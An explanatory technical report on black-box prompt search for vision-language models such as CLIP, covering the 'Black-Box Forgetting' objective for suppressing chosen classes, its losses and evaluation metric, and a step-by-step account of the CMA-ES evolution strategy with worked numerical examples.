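# Black-box prompt optimisation of vision-language models by evolutionary search

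## How a vision-language model classifies images, and what black-box access allows

Black-box prompt optimisation means searching for a text that changes what an AI model does, without looking inside the model or altering it. This report covers its use on vision-language models (VLMs), which process images and text together. Some VLMs classify an image by comparing it with short texts that name the possible classes. The prompt is the words around the class name, or whatever is used in place of words, and changing it can change the class the model assigns to an image.

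Researchers usually improve a prompt with gradients, which are computed through the model's weights (its internal numerical settings) and show how to adjust each part of the prompt. Someone who uses a model through a web service can't access its weights, so they can't compute gradients. They have to try a prompt, look at the result and try another. This kind of search is called derivative-free optimisation. Evolution strategies, one family of such methods, draw a batch of candidates at random, rank them by how well they did, and draw the next batch closer to the better ones.

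An operator might run such a search to narrow what a model recognises. Kuwana, Shibata and colleagues (2024), in *Black-Box Forgetting*, give the example of a driving system that has to recognise cars, pedestrians and traffic signs but not food or furniture. They look for a prompt under which the model fails on chosen classes and still recognises the rest. They argue that unneeded classes can lower overall accuracy, waste computation and leak information. A prompt cannot reduce the computation, though, since the same network runs either way. Guo, Wei and colleagues (2023), in *Black-Box Tuning of Vision-Language Models with Effective Gradient Approximation*, wrote for customers who want better accuracy on their own task from a model whose owner offers only a query interface. An attacker who controls the text might want the model to misclassify images.

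### From image to label

Most of this research uses CLIP, a model that OpenAI released in 2021. CLIP consists of two networks. The image encoder turns a picture into a list of numbers, called its embedding, and the text encoder turns text into a list of the same length. OpenAI trained the two networks on 400 million images with accompanying texts (Zhou, Yang and colleagues, 2021, *Learning to Prompt for Vision-Language Models*). Training raised the similarity between each image and its own text and lowered it for mismatched pairs. It used no fixed list of classes, so the user supplies one afterwards.

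To classify a photograph, the user writes one text per candidate class, typically "a photo of a [class]" with the name filled in. The text encoder turns the text for class i into an embedding wᵢ, and the image encoder turns the photograph into an embedding f. The score sᵢ is the cosine similarity of f and wᵢ, that is, the cosine of the angle between them: 1 if they point the same way, 0 if they stand at right angles. A function called the softmax converts the scores into probabilities that add up to one:

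pᵢ = exp(sᵢ / τ) / Σⱼ exp(sⱼ / τ)

The model predicts the class with the highest probability. The temperature τ is learned during CLIP's training. *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision* (2021), which introduced CLIP, limits τ so that scores are never multiplied by more than 100. According to the documentation of OpenAI's *CLIP*, the released code returns cosines multiplied by 100, which corresponds to τ = 0.01.

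Such a small temperature matters because the cosines lie close together. *CLIPScore* (2021), which uses them to measure how well a caption fits an image, reports no negative values, and *Faster Diffusion* (2023) quotes the same researchers as generally seeing values from roughly zero to roughly 0.4. The ratio of two classes' probabilities is exp((sᵢ − sⱼ) / τ), so at τ = 0.01 a lead of 0.01 in cosine makes a class about 2.7 times as probable as its rival, and a lead of 0.03 makes it about 20 times as probable. In the example that OpenAI supplies with the code, a picture of a diagram gets probability 0.993 for "a diagram", 0.004 for "a dog" and 0.003 for "a cat". These probabilities correspond to a cosine lead of about 0.055 for "a diagram" over "a dog".

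In this invented example with realistic magnitudes, the photograph shows a dog, and the candidate classes are dog, cat and car. The left-hand figures come from the usual prompt, "a photo of a", and the right-hand figures come from an altered prompt that all three classes share.

| Class | Cosine, usual prompt | Probability | Cosine, altered prompt | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| dog | 0.27 | 95.2% | 0.24 | 24.5% |
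| cat | 0.24 | 4.7% | 0.25 | 66.5% |
| car | 0.20 | 0.1% | 0.23 | 9.0% |

The photograph is the same and so is its embedding. No cosine moved by more than 0.03, yet the dog is now a cat. (Some papers leave τ out. Xing, Zhao and Sebe (2025), in *CLIP is Strong Enough to Fight Back*, print the rule without it. The same class wins, but the usual prompt's probabilities would come out at 34, 33 and 32 per cent, which matters to any search that uses the probabilities as its measure of success.)

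All three cosines moved because all three texts contain the prompt. The text encoder processes the whole sequence, including the class name, and CLIP takes its embedding from the marker at the end, so changing any of the shared words alters every wᵢ by a different amount. The model uses the same altered embeddings for every other photograph. A prompt that lowers the score for dogs may therefore also make the model misclassify some cats or cars, and only testing can show which. The probabilities depend only on the differences between the cosines, so they would not change if all the cosines fell by 0.05.

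Even ordinary changes in wording can affect accuracy. The CLIP paper reports that using "A photo of a {label}." instead of the bare label raised accuracy by 1.3 percentage points on ImageNet, a standard benchmark of photographs in 1,000 categories. Zhou and colleagues found that adding "a" before the class name raised accuracy by more than 5 points on Caltech101, a dataset of everyday objects.

### Soft prompts, hard prompts and CoOp

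CLIP's text encoder first splits a text into tokens, which are words or fragments of words from a vocabulary of 49,152, and looks up a vector for each one. In the CLIP versions relevant here, each vector has 512 numbers. A hard prompt consists of ordinary words or characters, so its vectors always come from that look-up table. A soft prompt's vectors can take any values, so most soft prompts have no equivalent in words. Each adjustable position in the prompt is called a context token.

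Zhou and colleagues developed CoOp (Context Optimization), which replaces "a photo of a" with M learnable vectors, followed by the vector or vectors of the class name. The default of 16 context vectors, each with 512 numbers, gives 16 × 512 = 8,192 numbers to learn. To train them, Zhou and colleagues computed the loss −log p for the correct class on a few labelled images per class, then sent its gradient back through the text encoder to adjust the context vectors. CLIP's own weights stayed fixed. In the version most relevant to what follows, all classes share one context. In another version, each class has its own context vectors, so adjusting them changes only that class's cosine similarity, although every class's probability still changes through the sum in the denominator.

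With 16 labelled images per class, CoOp beat hand-written prompts by about 15 percentage points on average over 11 datasets, and by more than 45 on EuroSAT, a set of satellite photographs. Accuracy rose less on ImageNet, from 58.18 to 62.95 per cent. However, the prompts fit their training classes rather closely, and a follow-up, *Conditional Prompt Learning for Vision-Language Models* (2022), showed that the learned context carried over poorly to new classes even within the same dataset.

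The learned vectors were also unreadable. Zhou and colleagues looked up the vocabulary entry nearest to each vector and found a few apt words, such as "fluffy" and "paw" for a dataset of pets, among fragments that made no sense together. They warned that the nearest word may not reflect what a vector means. *Your Model Already Knows Don't Teach It, Learn to Ask It* (2026) tried to translate learned vectors, or soft prompts, into text for newer models on an object-detection task. When the researchers asked the model to describe its soft prompt, it mostly returned the blank space they had used to initialise the vectors. A longer procedure, which collects the model's descriptions with the soft prompt active and then summarises them, produced a usable text prompt that scored 12.5 on detection (mean average precision, out of 100). The same procedure without the soft prompt scored 12.2, so most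 of the gain came from the describing and summarising. The soft prompt did add 4.1 points on aerial images, where the model was weak. In a small arithmetic task, the researchers got much better descriptions, often exact ones, as long as the question preserved the context in which they had trained the prompt.

If a black-box service accepts only text, a soft prompt is useless there until someone finds words that have the same effect.

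### Models that answer in text

*Vision Language Models* (2025), a survey of 26,000 papers, identifies two common designs, the dual encoder used by CLIP and the model built around a large language model. *Empirical Recipes for Efficient and Compact Vision-Language Models* (2026) describes a gradual convergence on the second design, the generative VLM, in which an image encoder passes its embeddings to a language model that writes the output. Most current commercial services use generative VLMs, but most research on black-box prompt search, including the work on suppressing classes, tests CLIP.

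To classify an image with a generative VLM, the user has to ask it for the class, because the model computes no text embedding per class and no cosine similarities to rank. *Adopting a human developmental visual diet yields robust, shape-based AI vision* (2025) did this with GPT-4o, Gemini-2.0-Flash and Llama-4-Scout, giving each model a list of the 1,000 ImageNet classes and instructing it to choose exactly one and reply with only its name. The prompt here is an instruction that the model may follow well or badly, and the output is text.

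*Why are Visually-Grounded Language Models Bad at Image Classification?* (2024) reports that GPT-4V and LLaVA, leading generative VLMs at the time, did markedly worse than CLIP on ImageNet, even though generative VLMs often contain CLIP's image encoder. The paper attributes the gap mainly to training data. The information needed to name a class was present inside the model, but the model could name the class only if it had appeared often enough in training. With enough data, such models matched the best classifiers.

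There is some evidence that a single shared prompt has less effect in these models. Hou, Mudunuri and colleagues (2026), in *Test-Time Hinting for Black-Box Vision-Language Models*, tested GPT-5 Nano, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite and Claude 4.5 Haiku on multiple-choice questions about photographs. A small helper model wrote a hint for each image and question, which raised accuracy by 3.8 to 7.7 points. Neither a fixed checklist of likely errors nor GEPA, a method that searches for one good instruction per task, reliably helped. The researchers suggest that the models already interpret the task correctly and that their errors depend on the particular image. The study aimed to improve accuracy, so its findings might not apply to prompts meant to make a model fail.

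### What a caller can send and receive

Papers use "black-box" for different degrees of access. The broadest lets the caller insert vectors into the text encoder and read back a score for every class. Sun, Shao and colleagues (2022) established this setup with a text-only model in *Black-Box Tuning for Language-Model-as-a-Service*. They assumed an interface that accepts a soft prompt along with a batch of texts and returns logits, the raw scores that go into the softmax. Their motivating case was GPT-3, which users accessed by sending text, but they ran their experiments on RoBERTa, a much smaller model.

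Kuwana and colleagues make the same assumption for *Black-Box Forgetting*. Their search proposes context vectors for CLIP, and their objective requires the model's confidence in every class. They do not use image embeddings, which Guo and colleagues treat as an optional extra. They acknowledge that their method is limited by its need for access to the context embeddings. Some real models will forbid this, and they leave those models to future research. This is a larger restriction than "black-box" suggests. Their example of a closed model is GPT-4V, but they tested the method on CLIP, which anyone can download. Their results show that the search can work without gradients, but not that it would work through an ordinary commercial interface.

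With less access, the caller can only send text and read scores. The searcher must then choose among words instead of searching over vectors, but each attempt still gives a finely graded result. Even a generative model can provide this if its owner exposes the logits. *Advanced Black-Box Tuning of Large Language Models with Limited API Calls* (2025) has a language model answer multiple-choice questions with a single letter and uses the logits of "A", "B", "C" and so on as class scores. It counts this as strictly black-box. Liu, Lin and colleagues (2023) disagree in *Language Models as Black-Box Optimizers for Vision-Language Models*. They consider logits privileged information that an owner has good reason to withhold, because outsiders could use them to copy the model's knowledge into another model.

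Liu and colleagues therefore allow themselves only text in and a predicted label out. *UI-Styler* (2025), a paper on ultrasound diagnosis, also treats predictions without scores as the realistic case for commercial models and for settings where privacy matters. Labels alone hide progress that scores would show. In the dog example above, a prompt that cut the dog's probability from 95 to 60 per cent would leave the label unchanged, because the label changes only when another class overtakes the dog. Liu and colleagues rate a prompt by its accuracy on the training images, which can take only eleven values when there is one image for each of EuroSAT's ten classes. Sun and colleagues chose a loss based on the logits because accuracy is too sparse a signal when labelled examples are few. Even at this strictest level of access, the evidence on classification comes from CLIP, which Liu and colleagues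 used as a stand-in for a closed model.

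## The objective: suppress some classes and keep the rest

A search over prompts needs a score to rank them. Kuwana and colleagues need one that improves when the model fails on the classes to be suppressed (the forget classes) and when it succeeds on the others (the retain classes). They must also choose what kind of failure they want, since a model can be wrong about an image of a dog in many ways.

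### Forgetting a class and unlearning data

The task comes from research on lifelong learning, in which a network learns one set of classes after another. Shibata, Irie and colleagues (2021), in *Learning with Selective Forgetting*, gave the example of a face-recognition system at an office entrance, which doesn't need to remember staff who have moved to another department. They divided the classes learned so far into a preservation set and a deletion set. The model should return the correct label for an image from the preservation set and any wrong label for an image from the deletion set.

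Their method relied on networks' tendency to forget old classes while learning new ones. During training, they blended a random colour pattern into the images, using a different pattern for each class. When the network moved on to new classes, they kept training it on the patterns of the classes they wanted to preserve and discarded the others. The network then forgot the unwanted classes as it learned the new ones. A model with frozen weights does not forget this way, so in the black-box setting the objective must explicitly reward failure on the unwanted classes. Shibata and Irie also co-wrote *Black-Box Forgetting* (NeurIPS 2024), which pursued the same class-level goal with a model that could be changed only through its prompt.

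Machine unlearning is a different problem, although it is also called "selective forgetting". The phrase appeared in the subtitle of *Eternal Sunshine of the Spotless Net* (2019), which is about removing information from a network's weights, before *Learning with Selective Forgetting* used it. Unlearning aims to match a model retrained without part of its training data. *Position* (Yoon, Jun and No, 2026) defines two forms of it for a model trained on a dataset D and a precisely specified subset F. Exact unlearning produces a model with the same probability distribution over its parameters as one trained from scratch on D without F. Approximate unlearning allows a small distance between the two distributions, measured on the parameters or on the model's behaviour.

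This standard can call for modest error rates on the removed data. In one experiment in *Eternal Sunshine of the Spotless Net*, the researchers removed 100 training samples and retrained, and the new model still classified 71 per cent of the removed samples correctly because it had learned enough from the rest. An unlearning method that made the model fail on all 100 would have missed its target. When they removed an entire class, the retrained model got every image of it wrong. Selective forgetting aims for total failure on the chosen classes and has no retrained model to match. Such a model would be hard even to specify for CLIP, because someone would first have to find which training pairs had taught it about dogs.

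Kuwana and colleagues draw this distinction in a footnote. They are less careful in their appendix, where they suggest that selective forgetting may offer an efficient way to honour the "right to be forgotten", under which people can ask for their data to be deleted. Changing the prompt can't make a model unlearn that data, because the weights trained on it stay the same. Yoon and colleagues, writing about language models, call changes to the prompt external filters, and they call it obfuscation when an objective makes a model's predictions diffuse. *Black-Box Forgetting* fits both descriptions.

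Deleting a class's training data doesn't guarantee that the class becomes unrecognisable. Cai, Kim and Joo (2026), in *Forgotten but Recognizable*, examined models retrained without certain classes. A simple linear classifier trained on their features could still recognise the missing classes, and it did better when the model was more accurate. A model may also stop reporting a class without having unlearned anything.

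### The two losses

For a photograph from a retain class, Kuwana and colleagues use the ordinary cross-entropy loss, as CoOp does:

L_retain = −Σᵢ tᵢ log pᵢ = −log p_true

Here pᵢ is the model's probability for class i, and tᵢ is 1 for the correct class and 0 for the others. The loss is zero when the model gives the correct class all the probability. For a photograph from a forget class, they use minus the average log-probability over all C classes, including the forget classes:

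L_forget = −(1/C) Σᵢ log pᵢ

The search minimises the plain sum of the two, L = L_retain + L_forget. The logarithms here are natural ones.

The two formulas are instances of one. Cross-entropy in general compares the model's output p with a target distribution q and equals −Σᵢ qᵢ log pᵢ. In the retain loss, the target puts everything on the correct class. In the forget loss, every class has the same target, qᵢ = 1/C. Adding and subtracting log C gives

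L_forget = log C + Σᵢ (1/C) log[(1/C) / pᵢ]

The sum on the right is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence from the uniform distribution u to p, written KL(u‖p). It is never negative and is zero only when p is uniform. The lowest possible forget loss is therefore log C, which is 1.10 for three classes, 2.30 for ten and 6.91 for a thousand. This minimum is the same for every prompt, so it does not affect their ranking.

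The pair of losses is older than *Black-Box Forgetting*. In *Reducing Network Agnostophobia*, Dhamija, Günther and Boult (2018) used both losses to train networks to respond weakly to objects outside their known classes, and proved that the loss on such objects is lowest when the output is uniform. In their setting, C counts only the known classes, and a uniform output is useful because the system can reject any image for which no class gets a high probability. In a network trained to read handwritten digits, the loss raised the average entropy (a measure of how spread out the probabilities are) on unfamiliar characters from 0.32 to 1.98, out of a possible 2.30.

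Suppose dog is a forget class and the candidates are dog, cat and car. The table shows four possible outputs for a photograph of a dog.

| Probabilities (dog, cat, car) | Forget loss | Entropy |
|---|---|---|
| 0.8, 0.1, 0.1 | 1.61 | 0.64 |
| 1/3, 1/3, 1/3 | 1.10 | 1.10 |
| 0.02, 0.97, 0.01 | 2.85 | 0.15 |
| 0.495, 0.495, 0.01 | 2.00 | 0.74 |

The loss in the top row is (0.223 + 2.303 + 2.303) / 3 = 1.61. In the third row, the model gives "cat" a probability close to 1 for an image of a dog, and the loss is 2.85. By this measure, this result is worse than leaving "dog" at 80 per cent.

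The reason is the model's confidence. The forget loss doesn't use the true label, so a model that gave "dog" 0.97, "cat" 0.02 and "car" 0.01 would also score 2.85. The loss can also come close to its minimum while the model still predicts "dog". At 0.4 for "dog" and 0.3 for each of the others, it is 1.11, within 0.01 of the minimum. The retain loss probably helps prevent this, because any probability the model gives to "dog" for a photograph of a car counts against the prompt, which favours prompts that lower the score for "dog" generally.

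For CLIP, the loss can be written in terms of the cosines sᵢ between image and text:

L_forget = log Σⱼ exp(sⱼ / τ) − s̄ / τ

where s̄ is the average cosine over all classes. At CLIP's small temperature, this is roughly the gap between the highest cosine and the average one, multiplied by 100. To make the loss small, a prompt has to bring the text for "car" about as close to the dog photograph as the text for "dog". In the invented example of the previous section, the usual prompt gives a forget loss of 3.38 and the altered prompt 1.41, even though the altered prompt still favours "cat" at 66.5 per cent.

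### Maximising entropy directly

The forget loss contains KL(u‖p), although Kuwana and colleagues describe it as maximising the entropy of the model's confidence. Entropy, −Σᵢ pᵢ log pᵢ, equals log C − KL(p‖u), so maximising it minimises the divergence with the two distributions swapped. Pereyra, Tucker and colleagues (2017) pointed out this relation between two techniques for discouraging overconfidence in ordinary training in *Regularizing Neural Networks by Penalizing Confident Output Distributions*. The description is right about the optimum, because entropy is highest and KL(u‖p) is lowest when the output is uniform. Dhamija and colleagues describe their version of the loss more exactly, as "not exactly identical to entropy".

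Entropy and the forget loss both favour the uniform output, but they can rank other outputs differently. Entropy weights each log-probability by the probability itself, so a class that the model has all but excluded adds very little. The forget loss weights every class equally, so a single probability close to zero can make it large. In the bottom row of the table, the model splits its probability between "dog" and "cat" and almost rules out "car". Its entropy is higher than in the top row, so a search for maximum entropy would prefer it. Its forget loss is also higher, at 2.00 against 1.61, so a search that minimises the forget loss would prefer the top row. With a hundred classes or more, most have nothing to do with dogs, but a low forget loss still requires the model to give each of them a non-negligible probability.

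They also differ in scale, which matters because the search adds the result to the retain loss. Entropy lies between 0 and log C, so with three classes the worst possible output would raise a prompt's loss by only 1.10 compared with the best. The forget loss has no upper limit, so a few dog photographs that the model classifies with high confidence can outweigh small gains on the retain classes.

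The forget loss and entropy also have different derivatives, which matters for methods that use gradients but not for an evolution strategy. The derivative of the forget loss with respect to a class's logit is pᵢ − 1/C. For entropy, Pereyra and colleagues give pᵢ(−log pᵢ − E), where E is the entropy. For "cat" in the third row of the table, these are 0.64 and −0.12. As the model approaches complete certainty, the derivative of the entropy shrinks to zero, so gradient descent would get almost no signal from the photographs whose predictions most need changing.

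### Why a dog should not simply become a cat

Kuwana and colleagues want the answers for forget-class images to be close to random, so that the answers carry no information about the class. They reject the more obvious objective of lowering the probability of "dog" on photographs of dogs, because the model might then label every dog a cat. They think an observer could infer from such a regular error which class someone had suppressed, a risk they call information leakage.

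The obvious objective, minimising log p_true, also has a mathematical problem, because log p_true has no lower bound. The search could keep improving its score by pushing the probability of "dog" from one in a thousand to one in a million, which changes no label, while performance on the retain classes got worse. The forget loss limits this because it cannot fall below log C.

The leakage argument is plausible, but Kuwana and colleagues did not test it experimentally, and work on class unlearning gives some reason to doubt it. In *Unlearning Isn't Forgetting*, Ebrahimpour-Boroojeny, Wang and Sundaram (2025) trained a network on every class except automobiles in CIFAR-10, a set of small images in ten classes. The network then classified most automobiles as trucks. One would expect this kind of concentrated error from a model that had never seen the class.

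They turned this into a test for an observer who knows which class is in question and wants to know whether the model was ever trained on it. The test measures how often the model's score for "truck" is high enough on an automobile for a simple classifier to label it a truck. The figure was 90 per cent for retrained models and between 7 and 77 per cent for ten existing unlearning methods, a difference that distinguished the unlearned models from the retrained ones. A flat output would also look suspicious, because a model that had never seen automobiles would not give "truck" and "frog" equal scores.

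Which pattern reveals more about the forget classes depends on what the observer can see and what they compare it with. Someone who sees only labels would notice dogs consistently labelled "cat" more easily than scattered errors. Someone who sees probabilities could identify the forget classes by finding where a normally confident model spreads its probability almost evenly across labels.

A much simpler way to stop CLIP reporting dogs is to delete "dog" from the list of candidate classes. In the previous section's example, "cat" would then get 98 per cent under the usual prompt. Ebrahimpour-Boroojeny and colleagues treat this operation, dropping the class and rescaling the other probabilities, as a first approximation to a retrained model. They found that real retrained models lean even more strongly towards similar classes. Choosing prompt search over deletion therefore requires either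 the leakage argument or a situation in which the user controls the prompt but not the list.

### Other aims from the same formula

The purpose of the forget term depends on the target distribution. If the target puts all the probability on "cat", the term becomes −log p_cat. The confident cat in the table, which has the worst score under the uniform target, now has a loss of 0.03, and the recognised dog has 2.30. Ebrahimpour-Boroojeny and colleagues imitate a retrained model by setting the forget class to zero in the target and tilting the remaining probabilities towards the classes most similar to it.

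A named wrong class is a natural choice for an attacker. *Double Targeted Universal Adversarial Perturbations* (2020) describes an attack that adds one fixed noise pattern to every image to move images of one chosen class into a chosen "sink" class while affecting other images as little as possible. *Comparative Evaluation of Recent Universal Adversarial Perturbations in Image Classification* (2023) gives the objective, which has two parts. The first lowers the score of the original class and raises the score of the sink class until the sink class leads by a set margin. The second is the retain loss, which is the ordinary cross-entropy on images of all other classes, multiplied by a weight α. The attacker needs the retain loss because a model that fails on everything soon attracts attention.

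*CD-UAP* (Zhang, Benz and colleagues, 2020) studies the less specific attack, in which any wrong label counts as success. It minimises α times a loss on the targeted classes plus β times a loss on the others, and notes that a larger β makes the attack stealthier but less effective. When the noise was computed only from images of the five targeted classes in CIFAR-100, accuracy fell by 63 points on those classes and by 54 on the other 95. The attack stayed within the targeted classes only when the objective also included images of the others. These experiments changed the images and used gradients, but the same difficulty applies to any objective of this form.

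In a plain sum of the losses, the number of images from each group acts as a weight. When batches were drawn at random from all the classes, only about one image in twenty came from a targeted class, and accuracy on those classes fell by just 8 points. When targeted images filled half of each batch, it fell by 49 points, but accuracy on the other classes also fell by 17 points. Multiplying the loss on the targeted classes by 19 had nearly the same effect. Using a plain sum, as *Black-Box Forgetting* does, is therefore also a choice about how much priority to give each group. Kuwana and colleagues also tried a version weighted towards the retain classes.

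### Forget error, retain accuracy and H

The losses guide the search, but researchers judge the finished prompt by its labels on test images. Forget error is the percentage of forget-class images that the model misclassifies. Retain accuracy is the percentage of retain-class images that it classifies correctly. Kuwana and colleagues combine the two in their harmonic mean:

H = 2 × forget error × retain accuracy / (forget error + retain accuracy)

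Before any search, CLIP has a forget error of 8.37 per cent and a retain accuracy of 89.05 per cent on the CIFAR-10 test, in which four of the ten classes are forget classes. The harmonic mean is H = 2 × 8.37 × 89.05 / (8.37 + 89.05) = 15.3. The ordinary average would be 48.7, even though the model has not yet been made to forget anything. The harmonic mean is closer to the lower of the two numbers, so a prompt needs both a high forget error and a high retain accuracy to score well.

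Kuwana and colleagues adapted H from a score by Shibata and colleagues. The earlier score uses the drop in accuracy on the deleted classes, measured from the best accuracy the model had previously reached on them, so an untouched model scores zero. H uses the error on those classes instead, so mistakes the model was already making raise it. On CUB-200-2011, a set of photographs of 200 bird species that CLIP often misclassifies, the untouched model already has a forget error of 46.2 per cent and an H of 46.3.

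Forget error also does not measure which wrong labels the model gives. A prompt that made the model label every dog a cat would score 100 per cent, although the forget loss is meant to prevent that. Labels drawn at random from ten classes would score only 90 per cent, because one in ten would be correct. The search in *Black-Box Forgetting* reached 96.1 per cent on CIFAR-10, so the model named the true class less often than chance, and its answers cannot have been fully random.

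Deleting the forget classes from the list of candidates would score very well on these measures. Forget error would be 100 per cent, because the model could no longer choose those classes. Retain accuracy could not fall, because removing a wrong candidate never makes a correct answer wrong. Given the untouched model's retain accuracy, H would be at least 94.2 on CIFAR-10, where the prompt search scores 95.1, and at least 63.4 on the bird photographs, where it scores 59.7. Kuwana and colleagues do not include this comparison.

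## The evolutionary search loop, step by step

The losses described above give each prompt a single number, which is all that CMA-ES (covariance matrix adaptation evolution strategy) needs from the model. Like other evolution strategies, CMA-ES samples batches of candidates and ranks them, but it also adapts the shape of the probability distribution it samples from. Kuwana and colleagues use it to suppress classes, and Sun and colleagues used it earlier to tune prompts for language models.

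Three quantities describe the cloud. The mean m is its centre, the step size σ is its overall width, and the covariance matrix C gives its shape. The diagonal entries of C set the spread along each coordinate, and the off-diagonal entries set how much two coordinates vary together. The cloud is round when C is the identity matrix I. Otherwise it is an ellipse, or an ellipsoid in higher dimensions.

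### One generation

Let n be the number of values in the search. These could be all the context vectors strung together, but in practice they are usually a shorter vector that a fixed random matrix expands into context vectors. The algorithm draws λ candidates:

xₖ = m + σyₖ, with yₖ drawn from N(0, C)

N(0, C) is the normal distribution with mean zero and covariance C. The caller turns each candidate into a prompt, puts it before every class name, obtains the class probabilities for the training images and computes the loss. In their CIFAR-10 experiment, Kuwana and colleagues used λ = 20 candidates per generation and 16 training images for each of the ten classes. Each generation therefore produced 20 × 160 × 10 = 32,000 probabilities, from which they computed 20 losses, one per candidate. They ran 400 generations on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet30 (30 ImageNet classes), and 800 on CIFAR-100 and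 the bird photographs.

The algorithm then sorts the candidates by loss and updates the cloud. The formulas below come from *The CMA Evolution Strategy* (Hansen, 2016), a tutorial by one of the method's inventors. They omit a safeguard for unusually long steps and the negative weights that Hansen's current defaults give to the worst candidates.

The new mean is a weighted average of the best μ candidates. If y₁, y₂ and so on now denote the steps in order of rank, then

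s = w₁y₁ + … + w_μy_μ
m ← m + σs

The weights are positive, add up to one and get smaller with rank. By default, λ is 4 plus 3 ln n rounded down, and the better half of the candidates receive weights.

The step size depends on whether successive moves of the mean agree. The algorithm keeps a fading sum of recent moves, which Hansen calls an evolution path:

p_σ ← (1 − c_σ)p_σ + √[c_σ(2 − c_σ)μ_eff] C^(−1/2) s
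σ ← σ exp[(c_σ/d_σ)(‖p_σ‖ / E‖N(0, I)‖ − 1)]

Here c_σ sets how quickly old moves fade from the path, d_σ damps the change in σ, and μ_eff = 1/Σwᵢ² is the effective number of candidates in the average. The factor C^(−1/2) undoes the stretching of the cloud, so that a move counts equally in every direction. E‖N(0, I)‖ is the path's average length under random ranking. If the mean keeps moving the same way, the path grows longer than that and σ rises, because fewer, longer steps would cover the same distance. If the moves cancel out, the path is shorter and σ falls.

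A second path, without the C^(−1/2), helps to reshape the cloud:

p_c ← (1 − c_c)p_c + √[c_c(2 − c_c)μ_eff] s
C ← (1 − c₁ − c_μ)C + c₁p_c p_cᵀ + c_μ Σ wᵢyᵢyᵢᵀ

The first term of the second line reduces the weight of the old covariance matrix. The last term, the rank-μ update, stretches the sampling distribution along the steps that did well in this generation, so similar steps become more likely in the next. It loses the sign of those steps, since y and −y give the same matrix yyᵀ. The middle term, the rank-one update, recovers sign information by using the evolution path, in which opposite steps cancel and repeated steps add up.

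On a bowl-shaped loss, the cloud works best when it is long in directions where the loss changes slowly and narrow in directions where it changes quickly. Hansen compares learning this shape to how quasi-Newton methods estimate a function's curvature from gradients. CMA-ES has to infer the same information from rankings.

### A worked example in two dimensions

Suppose the search has two dimensions and starts with m = (0, 0), σ = 1, C = I and both paths at zero. The algorithm draws four candidates and gives the best two weights of 0.7 and 0.3. (The default would be six candidates.)

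| Candidate | Loss | Rank | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0.5) | 0.9 | 1 | 0.7 |
| (0.2, −1) | 1.1 | 2 | 0.3 |
| (−0.5, 1) | 1.4 | 3 | 0 |
| (−1, −0.3) | 1.8 | 4 | 0 |

The new mean is

0.7 × (1, 0.5) + 0.3 × (0.2, −1) = (0.76, 0.05)

Both selected candidates have a higher first coordinate than the current mean, but their second coordinates lie on opposite sides of it, so the mean moves almost entirely along the first coordinate.

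For the step size, μ_eff = 1/(0.49 + 0.09) = 1.72, and Hansen's default formulas give c_σ = 0.43 and d_σ = 1.43. The path becomes p_σ = 1.08 × (0.76, 0.05) = (0.82, 0.05), with length 0.82. Under random ranking the average length in two dimensions is 1.25, so

σ ← exp[0.30 × (0.82/1.25 − 1)] = 0.90

The cloud shrinks by a tenth, partly because the path starts at zero, which keeps it short in the first few generations.

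For the covariance matrix, the defaults are c_c = 0.63, c₁ = 0.159 and c_μ = 0.034. The second path is p_c = 1.22 × (0.76, 0.05) = (0.93, 0.06). Writing a matrix as [first row; second row], the two new terms are

p_c p_cᵀ = [0.859, 0.057; 0.057, 0.004]
Σ wᵢyᵢyᵢᵀ = [0.712, 0.290; 0.290, 0.475]

and the update gives

C ← 0.807 × I + 0.159 × [0.859, 0.057; 0.057, 0.004] + 0.034 × [0.712, 0.290; 0.290, 0.475]
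= [0.968, 0.019; 0.019, 0.824]

The round cloud is now an ellipse, about 9 per cent longer than wide, with its long axis tilted 7 degrees from the first coordinate. The next four candidates will come from this ellipse, centred on (0.76, 0.05). One generation changes the shape only a little because four candidates provide weak evidence.

### Why only the ranks matter

The updates use the losses only to rank the candidates. If the four losses had been 1, 2, 3 and 400, the new mean, step size and covariance matrix would have been the same. Hansen describes this as invariance to any order-preserving transformation of the objective. Someone searching for a prompt can therefore multiply the loss by ten or take its logarithm without retuning the search.

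This holds for the total loss but not for its parts. Doubling the retain loss while leaving the forget loss unchanged can change which of two prompts ranks higher, so the weights discussed in the previous section still matter. A single photograph with an extreme loss can also change the ranking, because the search adds up the losses from all the photographs before it ranks the prompts.

Ranking limits the damage from noisy scores. In the example, the closest two losses differ by 0.2, so errors smaller than 0.1 in each would have no effect. A large error in the worst candidate's score would also have no effect if that candidate stayed the worst. But if noise raised the best candidate's loss from 0.9 to 1.2, the top two would change places and the mean would move to (0.44, −0.55) instead. Such an error can't move the mean arbitrarily far, but it can move it in a poor direction.

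Hansen suggests using larger populations for robustness, and updating the mean or the covariance matrix more slowly when the objective is noisy. He warns that the step-size rule fails to find nearly optimal step sizes when the noise is very strong. This noise is absent if the caller scores every prompt on the same images and the model is deterministic. The few training images may still be unrepresentative, and ranking does not correct for that.

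Tied scores are another difficulty because the order of tied candidates carries no information. Hansen recommends rethinking the objective when this happens. Ties mainly affect callers who see only labels, since losses based on probabilities seldom tie.

### Why many dimensions hurt

A covariance matrix for n values has (n² + n)/2 separate entries. CMA-ES must estimate them from a few rankings per generation, so its default learning rates fall roughly as 1/n². The table assumes 20 candidates per generation. Its last column applies Hansen's default rates to the update above and gives the number of generations before the starting matrix's weight falls to 37 per cent of its original value.

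| Values searched | Entries in C | Generations |
|---|---|---|
| 40 | 820 | 170 |
| 512 (one CLIP context token) | 131,328 | 26,000 |
| 1,000 | 500,500 | 98,000 |
| 8,192 (CoOp's 16 tokens) | 33.6 million | 6.6 million |

In 800 generations, a search over 1,000 values would replace less than 1 per cent of its starting covariance matrix. Its cloud of samples would stay almost round, so CMA-ES would in effect adapt only the mean and the step size. The evolution path can speed up learning considerably when the loss has one dominant direction, but nobody knows in advance whether a prompt's loss does.

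Even a search that started with the right shape would progress more slowly with more values to optimise. On a perfectly round bowl, the easiest case, Hansen's tutorial implies that a well-tuned evolution strategy cuts its distance from the optimum by about 22 per cent for every n candidates it evaluates, where n is the number of values. Evaluating 16,000 candidates therefore allows 400 such cuts with 40 values, but only about two with 8,192.

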